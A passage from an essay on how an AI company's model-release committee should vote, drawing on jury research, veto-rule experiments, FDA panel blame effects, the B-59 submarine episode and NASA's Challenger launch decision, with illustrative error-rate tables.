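It is less clear that the unanimous juries were more accurate. Hastie and colleagues consulted legal experts, who thought second-degree murder was the correct verdict and first-degree murder was untenable. All six juries that chose first-degree murder had seriously and persistently misunderstood the judge's instructions. But Saltzburg objects that a reasonable jury could have returned any of the verdicts, including not guilty. The real trial had ended in a conviction for second-degree murder, and the researchers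 and actors apparently knew this. That verdict may itself have been the kind of compromise that unanimity encourages.

Luck could also partly explain why none of the six first-degree murder verdicts came from a unanimous jury. Before any discussion, 28% of jurors in the ten-vote group favoured first-degree murder, compared with 21% in the unanimous group and 17% in the eight-vote group. Even if the groups had started with the same opinions and the rule had no effect, there was about an 8% chance that none of the six verdicts would come from a unanimous jury. The study is much better evidence about how jurors discuss a case than about whether they reach the right verdict.

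Saltzburg adds that nobody told the ten-vote and eight-vote juries to hear out the minority, and proposes instructing juries to do so. A company could put a similar instruction in its charter without changing the number of votes required.

The company can apply these jury results to release committees only in part. A jury that must be unanimous for either verdict has to keep talking when it is divided, because neither side can win without the other. On a release committee, a member who is determined to vote no can block the release alone. Members who favor the release have good reason to keep arguing, but the doubter does not have to explain the objection, so the committee may never hear the evidence behind it.

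### Real juries

Diamond, Rose and Murphy (2005) studied fifty real civil juries in *Revisiting the Unanimity Requirement*. Between 1998 and 2001, the Arizona Supreme Court let researchers film civil trials and the jury discussions that followed. Civil juries in Arizona have eight members, and six must agree to reach a verdict. Of the fifty juries, 33 agreed unanimously, 16 reached a verdict with at least one member dissenting, and one reached no verdict.

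In 37 of the 50 juries, someone mentioned before the verdict that they didn't need everyone's vote. This happened within the first ten minutes in 6 of the 16 divided juries, compared with 6 of the 33 unanimous ones. These numbers are small, and a jury that expects disagreement may look up the rule sooner. But the films also show jurors using the rule to end an argument. One foreperson, after learning that a dissenting juror had to stay in the room, told him "no offense, but we are going to ignore you." The dissenter said little after that. Other juries kept trying to persuade a dissenter whose vote they didn't need, and one jury applauded when its dissenter finally agreed.

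Diamond and colleagues found no sign that holdouts were cranks, as defenders of majority verdicts often picture them. The outvoted jurors resembled the others in age, education and occupation, and they talked about as much. None of them defended a position by misremembering the evidence or misunderstanding the law. They mostly disagreed with the majority about which witness to believe. In the 14 divided cases where the researchers knew what verdict the judge would have given, the judge sided with the majority in eight and with the holdouts in six.

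One jury case, about an injury on someone's property, closely resembles a safety review. The majority decided that the owner was not liable because he had not believed the site was dangerous. One juror pointed out that if the site was dangerous, the owner's belief made no difference. Then a vote showed that the majority had the six votes it needed, and the jury stopped discussing the judge's instruction. If the jury had needed this juror's vote, someone might have asked the judge about it.

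### Why twelve people nearly always agree

Long discussions do not necessarily change many verdicts. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 206 studies of juries published between 1955 and 1999. One of the most reliable findings was that the verdict most jurors favour on the first ballot becomes the jury's verdict over 90% of the time. Several of the experiments it lists found that the voting rule made no difference to verdicts. Diamond and colleagues reply that juries often talk for a long time before their first ballot, so comparing that ballot with the verdict misses any earlier persuasion.

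Deadlock is also uncommon. Diamond and colleagues cite an estimate that about 6.2% of criminal juries in large American cities fail to agree. Since 58% of hung juries have three or more holdouts, a rule requiring ten votes out of twelve would lower the figure only to about 3.6%.

Twelve people who voted independently would agree far less often than real juries do. If each of them reached the jury's verdict 95% of the time, all twelve would do so in only 54% of trials. In real juries, some members are persuaded by a good argument, and others give in. *Criminal jury verdicts aren't really unanimous* (2013), a blog post for trial lawyers, calls the rate of hung juries misleading because it does not count the jurors who conform.

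The odds of 8,630 to 1 that follow from seven yes votes at the AI company therefore apply only if members vote before they influence one another. If three members began with doubts and dropped them because the meeting was running late, the seven yes votes at the end are no stronger evidence than the four yes votes and three noes the committee started with, which give odds of 10.6 to 1.

The pressure to agree may be stronger on one side than the other. *A Jury of One*, a study of how jurors form opinions and how often they privately disagree with their jury's verdict, cites experiments in which minorities who favoured acquittal persuaded their colleagues more easily than minorities who favoured conviction. Judges tell criminal jurors to acquit if they have a reasonable doubt, which gives anyone arguing for acquittal an advantage. Doubters on a release committee have a similar advantage only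 if the charter makes the supporters of release prove that the model is safe.

### When silence counts as a yes

Committees that decide by consensus often do not hold a vote. The chair summarises the discussion, asks whether anyone objects, waits a few seconds and declares the proposal approved. This counts as consensus under the World Trade Organization's definition, so the decision depends on whether people with doubts are willing to interrupt.

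As before, each of the seven staff has doubts about 70% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones, independently of the others. Now suppose that a staff member with doubts objects only some of the time, and that one objection is enough to stop the release.

| Procedure | Dangerous models approved | Safe models approved |
|---|---|---|
| Counted vote, 7 required | 0.02% | 21.0% |
| Counted vote, 5 required | 2.9% | 85.2% |
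| Counted vote, 4 required | 12.6% | 96.7% |
| Consensus, half of doubters speak up | 4.9% | 47.8% |
| Consensus, 30% of doubters speak up | 19.2% | 64.8% |

Formally, consensus is nearly as strict as unanimity. But if half the members with doubts stay quiet, it approves more unsafe models and blocks more safe ones than a counted vote that requires five yes votes. If only 30% of them speak up, it does worse on both errors than a simple majority. A count of sincere votes uses all seven members' evidence, whereas consensus approves any model whose critics stay silent and still lets one member who raises a false alarm block a safe model.

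Minutes are also less informative when doubters stay silent. If half the doubters speak up, a meeting without objections implies odds on safety of about 88 to 1, which is weaker evidence than a recorded vote of five to two. The minutes will still show that the committee agreed, and someone who reads them a year later cannot tell whether nobody had doubts or three people did. This problem recurs in the history of NASA's launch meetings.

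The calculation assumes that members decide independently whether to speak, which is probably too optimistic. A member who sees six calm colleagues may conclude that their own worry is foolish, even though some of them are keeping quiet for the same reason.

### Experts who want to look competent

Doubters may also keep quiet to protect their reputations. *On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2005) cites the psychologist Irving Janis's account of the group that approved the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. The group had the information it needed, but some of President Kennedy's advisers did not share their serious reservations. One of them, the historian Arthur Schlesinger, later admitted that he held back for fear that it would seem presumptuous for a college professor to contradict the heads of great government institutions.

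In Visser and Swank's model, two experts decide whether to approve a project that looks like a bad idea without new evidence in its favour. Each expert is either competent or not, and neither knows which. A competent expert always judges the project correctly, while an incompetent one does no better than a coin flip. Two competent experts therefore never disagree, so outsiders who hear of a disagreement know that at least one expert is incompetent.

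Suppose that half of all experts are competent. If outsiders learn that two experts agreed, the chance that each is competent rises from 50% to 60%. If they learn that the two disagreed, it falls to 33%. So both experts, including the one who lost the argument, are better off if they argue in private and agree in public. Visser and Swank cite the committee that sets American interest rates, whose members argued a good deal in private but dissented in only 8% of votes on policy between 1966 and 1996.

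The same concern can change the decision as well as the way the committee presents it. If the experts approve a project only when both judge it to be good, outsiders can infer from an approval that they agreed. A refusal might mean that they agreed the project was bad or that they were divided. With the same numbers, outsiders raise their estimate of each expert's chance of being competent to 60% after an approval and lower it to 45% after a refusal. The experts therefore have a reason to approve projects that are not quite good enough, even if the company required unanimity to make approval difficult.

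Members who care most about their reputations have the strongest reason to hide bad news and exaggerate good news. If members cannot distort their evidence, Visser and Swank recommend unanimity, because it gives the deciding vote to whoever cares least about looking good. If they can, whoever chooses the rule has to weigh that benefit against the loss of honest discussion, and unanimity may not be the best choice.

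The model assumes that outsiders see the decision but never learn how the project turned out. That did not hold for the Bay of Pigs, which failed within days. A catastrophe caused by an AI model would probably ruin the reputations of the people who released it, and fear of that should make them more careful. But if an AI model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, 99 times out of 100 nobody will learn that the committee took too great a risk, and outsiders will see only that its members agreed.

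### Secret, simultaneous and open votes

A committee can vote by a show of hands, by going round the table or on paper. These methods differ in two ways that people often confuse: whether members know how others have voted before they choose, and whether anyone ever learns how each member voted. Signed ballots that everyone hands in together are simultaneous but not secret, so they stop members from copying one another but do not protect a junior employee from a manager who is angry about their vote.

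In Coughlan's straw poll, members vote secretly and simultaneously, and learn only the total. This suits a committee whose doubters are nervous about speaking up. A member who thinks nobody else is worried may discover that two others are, and all three can then speak with less embarrassment.

Secrecy also makes it easier to vote no. In the example where all seven members knew that a model was dangerous but each hoped that somebody else would stop it, they released it 6.8% of the time. If a secret ballot reduced the personal harm from voting no from a tenth of the benefit of stopping the model to a hundredth, that would fall to about 0.5%. Under unanimity, a secret ballot protects members who block a proposal but not those who approve one. Nobody can be sure who voted no if a proposal fails, but if it passes, everybody knows that every member voted yes, so nobody can later deny having approved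 it.

The disadvantage of a secret ballot is that members see the total but not the reasons for the votes. If the only vote against comes from the one member who understands biological weapons, the other six need to know that and to see the evidence that member has seen. Mathis's result also depends on members showing their evidence, which is difficult to do anonymously. A company can avoid much of this problem by collecting written concerns with the secret ballot and having somebody outside the committee read them out without names. A specialist's concern may still reveal who wrote it, but the committee will discuss it.

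Visser and Swank warn that openness such as publishing each member's vote may strengthen members' wish to hide their differences, even though it would seem to make the committee more accountable. The warning probably applies in a small company even if the public never sees the record, because everyone's vote quickly becomes known.

If a committee takes a secret ballot before discussion, the secretary should keep the count in the minutes, even if the members later vote unanimously for release. If the first ballot was four to three for release and the final vote was seven to nil, anyone reviewing the decision can ask what new evidence changed three members' minds. If nobody can name any, the first count is the better guide to the risk.

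## The veto as a separate power

When a committee requires unanimity, a member with a vague doubt must either vote yes anyway or block the release. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, argue for a rule under which each member can vote yes, vote no or veto, and a proposal passes if most members vote yes and nobody vetoes. A no vote then conveys doubt without blocking the proposal on its own, so members can save the veto for strong evidence.

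Unanimity and majority rule with a veto both let one member stop a proposal, but Bouton and colleagues prove that majority rule with a veto is "Pareto superior" to unanimity, meaning it leaves some members better off and none worse off. One reason is that if members never voted no without vetoing, the rule would work the same way as unanimity, so the extra option does not make them worse off.

In the model, as in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's, an odd number of members receive private signals, cannot talk and all want the right decision. The comparison depends on how strong one bad signal is. Bouton and colleagues call it decisive if the committee should refuse even when all the other members have good signals. With n members and even prior odds, a bad signal is decisive if

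P(bad | dangerous)/P(bad | safe) > [P(good | safe)/P(good | dangerous)]ⁿ⁻¹.

If a single bad signal is enough to justify rejecting a proposal, any member who has one should block it, and unanimity works as well as a rule with a separate veto. If one bad signal is not enough, unanimity gives worried members a reason to vote yes against their own signals, as Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed. Members who can vote no without vetoing can report their worry honestly and let the vote count decide.

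### Vague worries and strong warnings

So far, each of the seven staff at the AI company has received only one kind of bad signal, for 70% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. Suppose this signal comes in two strengths. For 40% of dangerous models and 0.1% of safe ones, a member finds a strong warning, such as a transcript in which the model gives working instructions for a weapon. For another 30% of dangerous models and 19.9% of safe ones, the member has only a vague worry. A strong warning is 400 times as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one, and a vague worry only 1.5 times as likely.

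As before, 10% of models are dangerous and a false approval is 300 times as bad as a false rejection, so the company should release a model only if the odds that it is safe are above 300 to 1. One strong warning should stop a release even if the other six members have good signals, because the odds are then only 8 to 1. One vague worry and six good signals give odds of about 2,100 to 1, and two worries and five good signals give about 530 to 1, so the company should release in both cases. With three worries the odds fall to 130 to 1, which is too low.

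The best policy is therefore to release a model if at least five members have good signals and nobody has a strong warning. The committee can implement this policy by requiring five yes votes and giving every member a veto. A simple count cannot implement it, because it treats a no based on a strong warning the same as a no based on the lack of a good signal.

| Rule | Dangerous models approved | Safe models approved | Average loss per model |
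|---|---|---|---|
| 4 votes | 12.6% | 96.7% | 3.81 |
| 4 votes, with vetoes | 1.4% | 96.0% | 0.46 |
| 5 votes | 2.9% | 85.2% | 1.00 |
| 5 votes, with vetoes | 0.63% | 84.7% | 0.33 |
| 6 votes | 0.38% | 57.7% | 0.49 |
| 6 votes, with vetoes | 0.17% | 57.5% | 0.44 |
| Unanimity | 0.02% | 21.0% | 0.72 |

The vetoes block very few safe models, since strong warnings about safe models are rare. They cut false approvals under majority rule by a factor of nine. The last row assumes that anyone with either kind of worry votes no. Unanimity does better if members with vague worries sometimes vote yes, but even at the best possible rate, about 60% of the time, the average loss would be 0.58.

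Committees still approve the fewest dangerous models under unanimity, and the case for it grows stronger as the stakes rise. Above a cost ratio of about 2,100, even one vague worry should stop a release. Members then have no reason to cast a plain no instead of a veto, so the two rules produce the same decisions.

### A test with coloured balls

*Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) compared the rules in 48 sessions at the University of Bonn, with 18 participants each. A computer secretly chose one of two jars, and each member of a group of nine saw one ball drawn from it. The group then voted, without talking, on which jar it was. Everyone earned 100 points if the group decided correctly and 10 if it did not. One jar corresponds to a safe proposal and the other to a dangerous one.

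Some groups had weak warnings, with signals that were right 70% of the time whether the proposal was safe or dangerous. Others had strong warnings, which appeared for 30% of dangerous proposals and only 1% of safe ones. A strong warning is 30 times as likely if the proposal is dangerous, while eight good signals together are only 16 times as likely if it is safe, so one warning should be enough to reject the proposal. The table gives the share of wrong decisions in the second half of each session, when people had got used to the game.

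| Rule | Weak warnings, predicted | Weak warnings, observed | Strong warnings, predicted | Strong warnings, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority with vetoes | 9.9% | 12.7% | 6.3% | 13.3% |
| Unanimity | 34.0% | 38.3% | 6.3% | 10.0% |
| Majority | 9.9% | 12.3% | 24.2% | 29.3% |

Majority rule with a veto was the only rule that did well with both weak and strong warnings. With weak warnings, groups using it made a third as many mistakes as groups that required unanimity. They made slightly more mistakes than those groups when warnings were strong, though chance could explain the difference, and both made far fewer than groups using a plain majority.

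Nearly all of the improvement over unanimity came from fewer false rejections. When five of the nine signals were good, for instance, unanimous groups approved only 4% of the time. When most signals were bad, groups rarely approved under either rule. The experiment suggests that a committee that replaces unanimity with majority rule and vetoes can approve many more safe proposals without many more false approvals. On this evidence, a committee that worries only about false approvals has little reason to switch.

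The wording of the ballot strongly affected how members voted. Bouton and colleagues also ran the veto rule with different labels, so that "abstain" counted as a plain no and a vote for the dangerous jar's colour blocked the proposal. The game was strategically the same, but 28% of members with weak warnings blocked the proposal, compared with 2% under the original labels, and mistakes rose from 12.7% to 36.3%. A company that adopts the rule should print "yes", "no" and "veto" on the ballot, so that nobody blocks a release when they only mean to register a doubt. Bouton and colleagues doubt that relabelling would mislead experienced voters such as Security Council diplomats.

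The players' only interest was in reaching a correct decision, and the two errors were equally bad for them. Members with shared aims can pool what they know under either rule if they can talk before voting. Bouton and colleagues report that the veto rule keeps its theoretical advantage when members disagree too much for honest discussion, but their proof does not cover a member who is afraid of losing their job.

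### Blame for saying yes

Two personal costs can distort a veto. The holder may face blame for letting a dangerous model through, and may pay a price for blocking one. Call these costs K and c, and measure both against the loss from one false rejection. If R is the cost ratio and p the chance that the model is dangerous, the holder does best to veto when

p > (1 + c)/(1 + R + K).

A veto holder who has a cost ratio of 300 and faces neither personal cost vetoes when the chance of danger is above 0.33%, which is the limit the company would want. If blame counts for as much as the catastrophe, so that K is also 300, the limit falls to 0.17% and the holder blocks some models that the company should release.

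Blame can do much more damage when many people vote. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* (Midjord, Rodríguez Barraquer and Valasek, 2014) uses the expert panels of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as its example. After the blood pressure drug Posicor led to more than 140 deaths, newspapers singled out the panel members who had voted for it, although the panel as a whole had made the mistake.

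In the model, experts vote at the same time, and approval requires more than a fixed share of their votes. Every member gains if the committee approves something good and loses if it approves something bad, with an additional penalty for those who voted yes. If the committee refuses, nobody finds out what would have happened, so nobody takes the blame. The members' signals are imperfect readings of the best available science, which may itself be wrong.

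Under these assumptions, a large enough committee refuses almost everything, however small the penalty and however rarely the science is wrong. A vote in a large committee hardly ever decides the outcome, but a yes vote always carries some risk of blame. Suppose the evidence looks good but has a 1% chance of being misleading, and each member values approval at 1. If a vote decides the outcome once in 1,000 times, voting yes is worth about 0.001 to the member but brings a 1% chance of blame. If blame counts as a loss of more than 0.1, each member prefers to vote no and hope that the others approve.

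The result depends on the shared error. If enough signals together always revealed the truth, a large committee would almost never approve something bad, so members would have little blame to fear and majority rule would still work as long as the penalty was not too big. When the science itself can be wrong, pooling the signals before the vote does not help, because the committee can still be wrong and each member would still prefer that others take the blame. Spreading the blame over more members does not help either, unless each member's share shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of members.

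The result applies as a committee grows without limit, and a committee of seven is far from that. In small committees, an additional member can make approval more likely by adding evidence. Midjord and colleagues report, however, that members of larger FDA panels voted for approval less often. Each additional member was associated with a 1.3% lower chance of a yes vote, or about 30% between the smallest panel and the largest. These figures come from a simple regression, and the agency may convene larger panels for more doubtful drugs, so panel size may not be the cause.

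Unanimity avoids the problem if members have pooled their evidence, because it prevents the free-riding that Breitmoser and Valasek observed under majority rule. Majority rule with vetoes loses this advantage. Members can express doubt honestly by voting no without vetoing, but a nervous member can use the same vote for self-protection, letting the release go ahead and pointing to the record if it ends badly.

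Members may also be blamed for wrongly voting no. Midjord, Rodríguez and Valasek (2017), in *Voting in large committees with disesteem payoffs*, include blame for both kinds of wrong vote and find that, when the science is fallible, a large committee may approve too much or too little, depending on which kind of blame weighs more. At an AI company, blame for a refusal will usually be vague, because an unreleased model has no users to show what benefits they missed. In later work, Midjord and Rodríguez Barraquer conclude that paying members whose votes turn out right is generally not a sufficient remedy. The size of the reward also has to depend on which option the committee chose and whether that choice was correct.

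### Why holders leave a veto unused

A personal penalty for blocking has the opposite effect. Suppose that the company's safety officer would lose a promotion by using the veto, and minds this 29 times as much as one false rejection. With R at 300 and no blame for approval, the formula gives a limit of about 10%. The officer would approve a model with a 9% chance of being dangerous, roughly 27 times the risk the company meant to accept. Someone reading the rules would not see this, because the officer's formal power has not changed.

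A veto is even weaker if the chief executive can dismiss its holder, appoint somebody more agreeable and bring the same model back the following week. A holder who foresees this may decide that a veto would lose them their job and delay the model by only a week. To be effective, a veto has to remain in force after the person who cast it leaves, and a successor must be able to lift it only by showing that the danger has gone.

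When several people hold vetoes, each may wait for another to act, as did the seven members who sometimes released a model they all knew was dangerous. If, as before, using a veto loses the holder a tenth of the benefit of stopping the model, two holders who cannot coordinate would both hold back 1% of the time. With more holders, the chance that nobody vetoes rises towards 10%.

Some people don't use a veto even when they risk nothing by using it. In the Bonn experiment, members with a strong warning had every reason to veto and couldn't lose a job or a friend over it, yet 12% of them cast a plain no and another 3% voted yes. Bouton and colleagues suggest that some people dislike settling a group's decision alone. Under unanimity, too, about 10% of members with a strong warning voted yes. The game was anonymous and played for a few euros, so a company should expect more hesitation when a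 launch date and several colleagues' bonuses depend on the vote.

### Stop-work authority and two-person rules

Many industrial companies give every worker stop-work authority, the right to halt a job that looks dangerous without asking a manager first. This amounts to a veto for everyone on site, and US rules have required it for offshore oil and gas operations since 2013. The people nearest a hazard often see it first, and if they were wrong, they can usually restart the job within hours.

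A company can easily grant this power, but workers find it hard to use. The crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon had it in April 2010, but carried on after a pressure test gave results that should have worried them. The well blew out, killing eleven people, and federal investigators named the crew's failure to stop work as a contributing cause. It is hard to measure how often workers fail to stop a dangerous job, because a company can count the stoppages but rarely knows how many times somebody saw a danger and said nothing. If a site has no stoppages in a year, it may be very safe, or its workers may be too frightened to speak up.

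Two-person rules for nuclear weapons work differently, because nothing happens until both people act. In an American Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers must turn their switches together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A launch also normally takes commands from two separate crews. Either officer can stop their own centre from sending its command by doing nothing, so a frightened or undecided officer blocks that command by default. A safety officer can block a release in the same way when it needs their signature.

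This arrangement guards well against one person who has gone mad or means harm. If each of two officers would wrongly launch in one case in 100, independently of the other, both would do so in one case in 10,000. The arrangement guards much less well against a mistaken order from above. The president can order a launch alone, and both officers receive the same order and check only whether it is genuine, not whether it is wise.

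### The submarine B-59

The most famous veto in the history of nuclear weapons, Vasily Arkhipov's aboard the Soviet submarine B-59, may not have been a veto. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships and aircraft cornered the submarine, which carried a nuclear torpedo. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, came close to using it. According to the Arms Control Association's *Apocalypse Averted*, the three top commanders on board had to agree to a launch, and Arkhipov, one of the three, refused.

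Popular accounts disagree about the rule. National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) calls the details controversial and gives the usual version, in which every submarine captain in the group needed the consent of all three senior officers aboard. In The Past's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, only B-59 needed three officers to consent, and the other boats needed two.

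Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on B-59, gave a different account in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. The submarine was still underwater, its batteries were nearly flat and men were fainting from the heat and bad air. After an especially violent explosion, Savitsky ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to make it ready, shouting that the war might already have started. Savitsky then calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov mentions no vote and no rule that the three had to agree.

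Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, placed the crisis after B-59 had surfaced. The National Security Archive (2022), a research institute in Washington, recounts what he told one of its historians. Savitsky took American searchlights and gunfire for an attack, called for an urgent dive and wanted the nuclear torpedo prepared. A signalling officer was blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below at once. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

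Ketov was not there, and Orlov did not witness the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, but in a 1997 talk he left out his own part and avoided discussing the nuclear torpedo. The two versions also conflict over when Savitsky gave the order. Peace News notes that Orlov and two other officers from B-59 all say he gave it before the submarine surfaced. There may have been two incidents, or one that people remembered differently.

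The best support for a three-officer rule comes from Svetlana Savranskaya, who directs the National Security Archive's Russian programmes. A news article on the Archive's website (2022) reports her saying that two other officers would have had to confirm Savitsky's order before a launch. She is a leading expert on the episode, but the article cites no document for the rule, and the Archive's own account of the incident does not mention it. Soviet records of the submarine operation remain classified.

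It is therefore fairly well established that Savitsky wanted the torpedo ready and that Arkhipov helped to change his mind. It is uncertain whether Arkhipov's consent was formally necessary, and neither Orlov nor Ketov describes him refusing it. Arkhipov was aboard B-59 as the brigade's chief of staff, so his standing may have mattered more than any rule. The case is good evidence for having a calm, senior colleague in the room, but it does little to show that a veto works under pressure.

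### Choosing who can block, and for how long

A company that wants a veto has to decide how many people should hold it. Suppose each of the seven members independently finds grounds to veto 40% of dangerous models, and fear of blame leads each to veto 5% of safe ones. The designs then compare as follows, counting only vetoes.

| Who can block | Dangerous models blocked | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
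| One safety officer | 40% | 5% |
| Any one of seven members | 97% | 30% |
| Any two of seven, acting together | 84% | 4% |
| The safety officer alone, or any two others | 86% | 8% |

Requiring two members to join in a veto reduces false alarms, because two people rarely raise the same one by chance, and it spares each of them from objecting alone. But it fails if only one member can recognise the danger. The member who understands biological weapons would have to persuade a colleague who does not, perhaps an hour before the launch. The last design in the table avoids this if the safety officer is the specialist. All the figures for several veto holders would be worse if the members relied on the same test report.

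A single officer with a veto knows that nobody else will act, so is not tempted to wait. But a single officer is also easy to pressure. A fixed term helps protect against this, as does a rule that only the board can dismiss the officer. Management must also be unable to overrule the veto. NASA's safety chief and chief engineer had no such veto in 2006, when they both voted against a space shuttle launch and the agency's head overruled them.

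An outside body has less to fear from the chief executive than an employee does, although it may see less of the evidence and have less time to study it. US rules for research on human subjects give a strong veto to review boards, which must include at least one member from outside the institution. A university may reject an experiment that its board has approved, but it cannot overrule the board's refusal. OpenAI gives the power to halt releases to a committee of its board of directors, which is more independent than an employee but less so than a true outsider.

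A veto can also expire. Britain's House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year, after which the elected House of Commons can pass them without its consent. On a release committee, a 30-day veto does less harm than a permanent one if the holder is wrong, so a hesitant officer may be more willing to use it. It suits cases where another test could settle the question within the month. But management can wait for the veto to expire. When it does, the committee should vote on the model again, using new evidence, and the holder should be able to renew the veto if the test never took place.

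Requiring reasons makes a veto harder to abuse. Since 2022, the UN General Assembly has met to debate each veto cast in the Security Council. The country that cast it can explain itself there, but the veto stands regardless. An AI company could go further and require a written account of the danger and of the test result that would show it had been resolved. The engineers would then know what to fix, and a veto cast only to avoid blame would be hard to justify in writing. But the requirement could also silence a member who has a bad feeling about a model and cannot yet say why. The company should therefore not require reasons for ordinary votes, so that this member can still vote no.

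## Who votes and who can overrule: NASA launch decisions

A strict voting rule works only if the relevant people have votes that count and nobody can quietly set the result aside. Both conditions have failed at NASA, the American space agency. Official investigators have published much of what its managers and engineers said at the time. The space shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. Challenger broke up after launch in January 1986 and Columbia during re-entry in February 2003, and each accident killed all seven people aboard.

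### Challenger: a unanimous vote of four

Morton Thiokol, a Utah contractor, made the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters, which had rubber O-rings in their joints to keep hot gas from escaping. On 27 January 1986, the day before a planned launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature would fall well below freezing that night. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and gas had leaked past some of them, leaving black soot. Roger Boisjoly, who had inspected those joints, feared that colder rubber would move too slowly to seal.

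According to testimony before the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with O-rings below 53°F in a teleconference with NASA managers the evening before the launch. Joseph Kilminster, who signed the company's certificates for the boosters, supported him. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against it, which in practice gave Thiokol a veto.

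Kilminster then asked for five minutes off the line, but Thiokol's staff talked among themselves for about thirty. About ten engineers and four senior managers took part. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, told the Commission that he polled only the managers "because we had already established that we were not going to be unanimous." He asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. All four managers, including Lund, chose to launch.

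When the teleconference resumed, Kilminster read out the new recommendation. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

Nobody counted how many engineers supported or opposed the launch, so the split is uncertain. Boisjoly remembered no engineer speaking in favour of launch. Mason thought five or six engineers had doubts, and Lund guessed about as many were content to fly. When a member of the Commission asked for Thiokol's four best experts on the seals, Lund named Boisjoly, Thompson, Jack Kapp and Jerry Burns. Boisjoly and Thompson opposed the launch, Kapp later told Lund he would have made the same decision as the managers, and Lund did not know Burns's view. The table applies two voting rules to these estimates, assuming ten engineers.

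| Who votes | Yes | No | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four managers | 4 | 0 | Launch | Launch |
| Managers and engineers, using Lund's guess | 9 | 5 | Launch | No launch |
| Managers and engineers, if every engineer was opposed | 4 | 10 | No launch | No launch |
| The four seal experts, if Burns was in favour | 2 | 2 | No launch | No launch |

Once Mason had limited the poll to four managers, the number of votes required made no difference. Requiring a simple majority of the seal experts would have been a stricter test than requiring unanimity among the managers.

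Unanimity among the four gave Lund the power to stop the launch, which he had argued against earlier that evening. He explained that NASA usually made Thiokol prove that a booster was ready, but this time Thiokol felt it had to prove that it wasn't. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he told the Commission. The evidence was inconclusive because gas had also leaked past the O-rings on a flight at 75°F. When the evidence is inconclusive, a voter who has to prove danger will approve a launch that he would refuse if he had to prove safety.

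Mason denied that pressure from NASA had determined the decision and said it was normal for the agency to test a contractor's reasoning. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

### Approvals that nobody checked

Formally, a shuttle launch needed approval at four levels. The contractors certified their own parts, project managers at NASA's centres reviewed them, the shuttle programme manager in Houston reviewed the whole vehicle, and an associate administrator at headquarters chaired the final review. The teleconference took place between the two lowest levels. The programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, and the associate administrator, Jesse Moore, did not know about it when they approved the launch. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, had heard that some people at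 Thiokol were worried, but also that Thiokol and Marshall had reached a "unanimous position."

Stanley Reinartz, the Marshall manager responsible, told the Commission that he would have informed Houston if the teleconference had ended with a recommendation not to launch. Because the recommendation was to launch, and broke no written launch rule, he treated the matter as one for his own level. Senior officials therefore had no chance to review the approval. Referring only refusals to them allows them to correct a mistaken refusal but not a mistaken approval.

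Political scientist C. F. Larry Heimann studied this trade-off in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (1993). He started from Martin Landau's work on redundancy in government, which treats overlapping units as a way to make an organisation more reliable. Heimann's theory covers both false approvals and false rejections, and he applied it to NASA before and after the Challenger accident.

Whether a second reviewer makes a launch safer depends on how the reviews are combined. Reviews in series work like Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy, where every reviewer must approve, and reviews in parallel work like their polyarchy, where one approval is enough. The comparison below assumes that each reviewer judges independently and is as reliable as the seven staff in the earlier examples.

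| Arrangement | Dangerous launches approved | Safe launches approved |
|---|---|---|
| Four reviewers in series | 0.8% | 41% |
| Two reviewers in series | 9% | 64% |
| One reviewer | 30% | 80% |
| Two reviewers, the second seeing only refusals and able to reverse them | 51% | 96% |

NASA's organisation chart resembled the first row. For the O-rings, the process Reinartz described was closer to the third row, or to the last if Houston was willing to overrule a refusal. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how an organisation can change the errors it makes by changing what it passes up to higher levels, without changing its formal rule.

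A project manager could also waive a launch restriction. After an O-ring eroded in 1985, Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, placed a launch constraint on later flights, meaning that a shuttle should not fly until somebody had dealt with the problem. Mulloy waived the constraint for six flights in a row before Challenger's last flight. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the constraint or the waivers. The Commission found that the waivers appeared to have come at the expense of safety, and that no system required every level of management to consider them.

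After the accident, NASA created a separate safety office at headquarters, in effect adding another reviewer in series. Heimann's later book, *Acceptable Risks*, compares NASA with the US Food and Drug Administration. Political leaders tell both agencies not to hold back useful technology, while the public tolerates very few accidents. An agency under this pressure may relax its checks after years without a disaster and restore them after the next one.

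### Columbia: asking the wrong people

During Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. The Debris Assessment Team, a group of engineers, had to work out how much damage it had done. They wanted photographs of the wing in orbit, which the US military might have been able to take. The decision was therefore whether to look for damage before bringing the crew home, rather than whether to launch.

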